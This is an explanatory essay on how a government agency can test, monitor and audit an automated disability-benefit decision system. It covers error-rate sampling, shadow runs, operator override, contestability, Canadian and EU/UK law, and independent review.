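Suppose the system wrongly refuses nobody in a test of 300 claims. This could be luck. If it wrongly refused people in 1% of all claims, the chance of finding no wrongful refusals in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a year could still wrongly refuse about 1,000 claims.

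If n checked claims contain no errors, the highest error rate p consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n.

| Claims checked | Wrongful refusals found | Highest rate still allowed | Wrongful refusals per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | About 10% | About 10,000 |
| 300 | 0 | About 1% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 3 | About 2.6% | About 2,600 |
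| 3,000 | 0 | About 0.1% | About 100 |

The first row matters most for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 claims come from people with learning disabilities, the system could decide all 30 correctly and still wrongly refuse up to about 10% of that group. To lower that limit to 1%, the agency has to deliberately select 300 claims from the group. It can't do that for a rare disease with 40 claims a year, so officials should keep deciding those claims.

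The agency can learn more about wrongful refusals from the same number of checks by sampling only refused claims. Suppose the system refuses 40,000 people a year and the agency finds no mistakes in 300 random refusals. About 400 of the 40,000 refusals could still be wrong, compared with 1,000 if the 300 had been drawn from all claims. To detect wrongful grants, the agency needs a separate sample of approvals.

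An agency that tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one to show a disparity by chance, even if the system treats everybody alike. It should retest that group on fresh claims before deciding whether the disparity is real.

The agency also has to set the acceptable limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent two years on the system will be tempted to decide that 2.6% is fine. A reasonable limit is the staff's own rate of wrongful refusals, measured the same way. If the reviewers are wrong in 2% of claims, the agency cannot show that the system's error rate is below 1%, however large the sample.

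### 5. The shadow run

For three months, the system processes all 25,000 new claims on the day they arrive. Officials decide the claims as usual without seeing its results. A panel then re-examines 300 randomly chosen claims from each kind of disagreement between the system and the officials.

| System's result | Officials' decision | Claims | Panel finds claimant eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the officials' | Same as the system's | 23,000 | Checked by a separate sample |
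| Refuse | Approve | 1,400 | 70% |
| Approve | Refuse | 600 | 40% |

Although the system and the officials agreed in 92% of cases, the system would have wrongly refused about 980 people whom the officials approved. The officials wrongly refused about 240 people whom the system would have approved. Excluding errors they share, the rate of wrongful refusals is 3.9% for the system and 1.0% for the officials.

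This seems to contradict the clean sample of 300. At an error rate of 3.9%, the chance of such a sample would be less than one in 100,000, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. The results differ because the closed files contained doctors' letters that arrived two months after the claim, while in the shadow run the system decided before the letters came. The agency had known about the wait for letters since the first check, but nobody had connected it with the test on closed claims. A limit on the error rate calculated from a sample applies only to claims of the same kind, so the limit from closed claims didn't cover claims still waiting for letters.

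The system's approvals are much better. It would have wrongly granted about 360 allowances that the officials refused, while the officials wrongly granted about 420 that it would have refused. The agency therefore lets the system approve claims but not refuse them. Over three months, the system would approve 14,200 claims immediately and leave 10,800 for officials to decide after the letters arrive.

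At Veterans Affairs Canada, which pays benefits to former members of the Canadian forces, a person is in charge of every decision. According to the department's *Claim Summary Tool (CST) Q&As*, an AI tool summarises a disability application, and an employee may approve the claim from the summary without going through every document. If she doesn't approve it, she must review the entire file before finalising her decision.

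This is a sensible rule, because an omission from the summary can't by itself lead to a refusal. But it may not protect someone whose award is too small. If the summary mentions a veteran's knee injury but not its severity, the employee may approve the claim without seeing the evidence of how severe it is. The department says it successfully tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it, though the Q&A gives no figures. Publishing how many decisions differed, and in which direction, would make that claim much more useful.

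If the agency moves from a shadow run to a pilot in which results take effect, it should ensure that nobody in the test ends up worse off than under the old system, as Landau and colleagues also suggest.

### 6. Whether operators can and do override

Officials will still decide 10,800 claims every three months, and the company wants to print the system's scores at the top of each file. To find out whether officials would ignore the scores, the agency takes 200 closed claims from people who were clearly eligible. It gives officials 100 of the files with scores falsely lowered to point towards refusal, and the other 100 with no scores.

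If officials approve 80 of the files without scores but only 55 of those with false ones, the false scores are causing them to refuse eligible people. This test measures how officials respond to false scores, so the agency has to repeat it with the system's real scores, most of which will be right. If the real scores cause more errors than they prevent, the agency should remove them. It could instead show them only after an official has recorded her own view, then test whether that helps.

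The agency should also measure how long it takes an official to override the tool's score, since busy officials may accept a low score if rejecting it requires a supervisor's signature. Landau and colleagues extend their recommendations to tools that only advise an official, because the advice can in effect determine the decision, as with Schufa's credit scores.

### 7. Whether a person can contest the result

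The agency writes 40 trial refusal letters, each based on a claim with a planted mistake, such as a record belonging to someone else with the same name. It asks former claimants, including people with learning disabilities, to say why the claim failed and what evidence would correct the mistake. If most can't, the agency has to rewrite the letters. It then takes some of the cases through a practice appeal to see whether the correction reaches someone who can act on it.

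Human officials write unclear letters too, so the agency should run the same test on its existing ones. *The Veterans Affairs Canada Internal Review Process* (Office of the Veterans Ombud, 2025), which covers benefits other than disability benefits, reports complaints from veterans that they don't understand why the department refused them, and suggests that they are right to question the letters.

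Landau and colleagues also argue that a decision must be reproducible. If someone challenges it a year later, the same inputs must produce the same output. The agency therefore has to keep each version of the software, the model's parameters and the exact documents it processed. Suppose a claimant's lawyer asks why the system gave her client only 3 points for cooking. If the agency reruns the claim without these records and gets 8, it can't tell whether the original result came from a missing page, a software update or chance.

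A language model's results are harder to reproduce than those of Arkansas's flowchart. Many language models choose words partly at random, and the supplier might withdraw the version that the agency used. The agency can test reproducibility by rerunning 1,000 stored claims every month and counting how many results change. A reproducible result may still be wrong, but the claimant and the agency can look for the cause. Landau and colleagues suggest that some techniques may be incompatible with contesting decisions, and that agencies shouldn't use them where people need to be able to contest a decision.

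### 8. Monitoring, rollback and repair

Seven months after launch, the company updates the language model, which starts to treat "uses a wheelchair independently" as no difficulty in getting around. The fault affects 1% of claims. A random check of 100 claims a month would miss it in about 37% of months (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a check of 300 would miss it in about 5%. Blocking every update until it has passed the earlier tests would be better still.

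Landau and colleagues want every such system to have an off-ramp, so that an agency can stop using automation if the system turns out not to be contestable enough. They recognise that stopping is a hard decision once the agency has spent a lot of money. They also advise agencies to monitor how often people challenge decisions, since a high rate may point to a flaw. A low rate is weak evidence that the system works if claimants can't understand their letters.

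If the agency has dismissed the officials who used to approve 60,000 claims a year, it can't switch the automated system off without leaving claimants to wait. It should keep enough trained staff to take over, and practise by switching the system off for a day every few months. It should also decide before launch who may order a shutdown, and that person shouldn't be a manager whose bonus depends on the system's success.

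Stopping the software doesn't help the people it has already harmed. In this case, the wheelchair users' claims went to officials instead of being approved immediately, and some officials trusted the low scores and refused the claims. The agency should find every claim that the faulty version scored, reopen the refusals without waiting for appeals, and pay arrears. It can do this only if it recorded which version scored each claim.

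### Canada's impact assessment

Canada requires federal departments to do part of this analysis. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in force since 2019, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including technology based on fixed rules.

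The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that a department must complete at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The percentage score places the system at one of four levels.

Suppose the allowance system gets 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at level III (51% to 75%). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. But a department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk may deduct 15% from its risk score. This deduction lowers the 90 points to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to level II, where a computer may decide alone.

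A department can avoid the requirement for a human decision by giving good answers about consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy. That may be reasonable if those measures work, but the wheelchair users would still need someone to correct the system. The scoring is also weak because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a system look safer on the risk questions. The department should have to find out the answer or take the highest score.

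Under the 2023 text of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments must test for unintended bias before launch, consult their lawyers from the concept stage and tell people how to challenge a decision. Systems at impact levels II and III need a review by at least one outside or government expert. Those at level IV need reviews by at least two, plus approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

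Departments publish their final assessments. In January 2024, Veterans Affairs Canada released one on Canada's Open Government Portal for automation to support disability benefit decisions. It was one of 22 that departments had published by August that year, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). The department published another in February 2026 for its summary tool. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) says that each summary links to the original documents. Those links should make it quicker to check the summary, but they won't help an employee notice a document that the summary left out.

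Departments can be candid in the completed forms. In one for employment insurance, from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department cites a backlog and lower costs as its reasons for automating. The system would close recalculations that have no impact on a claimant and prioritise those likely to change a benefit. From this description, an outsider knows to ask how many of the closed recalculations would have changed someone's benefit.

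### European and British law

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) says the provider must assess and reduce the system's risks and prepare detailed technical documentation. The provider is generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. Public bodies that use such a system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission says it is preparing a template for that assessment.

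These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). An agency that launches its system before the duties apply could still follow them, and it would be unwise to skip the tests because of the delay.

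A provider may also claim that its system is exempt, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the provider must assess whether the exemption applies and document its reasons before putting the system on the market. The Commission's guidelines would count components together if their combined output materially influences a decision, so the company in the example couldn't easily argue that its language model only scores documents and that the points rule is not AI.

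The Act has a larger gap for disability benefits. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover programs like Robodebt and those used in Arkansas. Canada's broader definition is better suited to the kinds of systems that have failed.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the limit on solely automated decisions that the EU's highest court applied to Schufa. It covers fixed rules as well as AI. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes that the regulation expanded an earlier directive's protection. Article 22 makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Health data get stricter protection. A government can therefore still automate benefit decisions, but it has to pass a law that includes the safeguards.

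The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of Article 22, so organisations may now make serious decisions by computer alone on a wider range of legal grounds. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. The stricter limits largely remain where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, so the change affects disability claims less than, for example, claims for help with rent. The main danger is that a tenant may lose her rent support before a person has looked at her case.

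### Who should do the checking

The builders should test the system first, because they know the code and can fix mistakes easily. But the company wants to sell the system, and the agency's managers have usually promised savings, so neither should make the final judgment. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, reviewed the disparities in its own fraud model and concluded that they raised no immediate concerns of discrimination, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department may have been right, but it was judging its own work, and people who depend on it for money have little reason to trust its conclusion.

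An independent auditor can be more credible if she has the right powers. Australia's Ombudsman was independent when he examined Robodebt, but the departments misled him about the legal advice. An auditor of the allowance system should be able to choose her own sample, see the code, the data and all legal advice, question staff without their managers present, and publish her findings. She should also be able to delay the launch until the agency responds to them, because otherwise the agency could ignore her report and go ahead.

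A separate body, such as a national audit office, should choose the reviewer and set the fee, because a reviewer who hopes for more work from the department deploying the system may be too lenient. The reviewer should also have to disclose any earlier work for the company that built the system. Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive on automated decision-making, the department itself consults the expert, which can be a contracted company in the relevant field. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published a guide to such reviews in January 2025.

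Outside researchers can criticise more freely than insiders and may think of tests that nobody inside has tried, but they usually lack access. The agency could give them the rules, a working copy of the system and a set of invented claims without exposing any claimant's medical records. They couldn't measure the real error rate this way, but they would have found the case of the man with 10 points within hours.

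The company might refuse all of this because its code is a trade secret. The agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Landau and colleagues say contractors should be required to deliver contestability as a core feature and should not be able to use trade secrecy to frustrate a challenge. Canada's directive requires departments to keep a copy of every released version of proprietary software. They must also retain the right to test it, and to let outside parties audit it, when an investigation or court case requires this. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, which protects the company from its competitors without hiding its mistakes from claimants. If the company still refuses, the agency should buy a different system.

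Much of the most useful criticism will come from insiders. An official who has decided disability claims for 20 years may notice a problem within a week, but she may also fear retaliation if she delays a minister's project. She needs a way to object in writing to someone outside the project, such as the auditor, and legal protection from dismissal or demotion if she does. The company's employees should have the same protection. In the EU, whistleblower protections also cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. The person who approves the launch should receive both the objection and the agency's reply, so that nobody can later claim the problem was never raised.

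### Whether impact assessments change decisions

There is little direct evidence that these assessments change what governments do. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines a related measure, the register of AI systems that Canada published in November 2025. The register describes 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies, and 86% of the systems are for internal use. The descriptions emphasise technical capabilities and efficiency but obscure how much discretion staff have, how they are trained and how they deal with uncertainty. Das and colleagues warn that such registers can turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise".

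That criticism of the register is fair, but they analysed its text and did not observe how officials use the systems. The impact assessments ask about reversibility, appeals and effects on disabled people, so they are not necessarily as empty as the register. Das and colleagues cite research indicating that an impact assessment's value depends on the institution's incentives and how it carries out the assessment.

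Outsiders can sometimes get more information by requesting it. In response to a request, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development released compliance checklists, a rights and ethics assessment for each of two automated processes, and a report on safeguards, but withheld some information (*ADM reviews, assessments and complaints*, 2025). These documents can show which questions officials considered, but a completed checklist doesn't prove that anyone would have stopped the project if the answers had been bad.

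Canada could find out fairly easily whether its assessments change the systems they cover, because departments complete each assessment twice and publish the second version as the final result. If they also published the first, researchers could count how many systems gained an appeal route, lost a risky input or moved from automatic refusals to human ones between design and launch. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, so the researchers would have to ask the project teams why they made them. They would also need a list of the projects that departments abandoned after the first assessment, since an assessment that led a department to abandon a bad system may never appear on the public portal.
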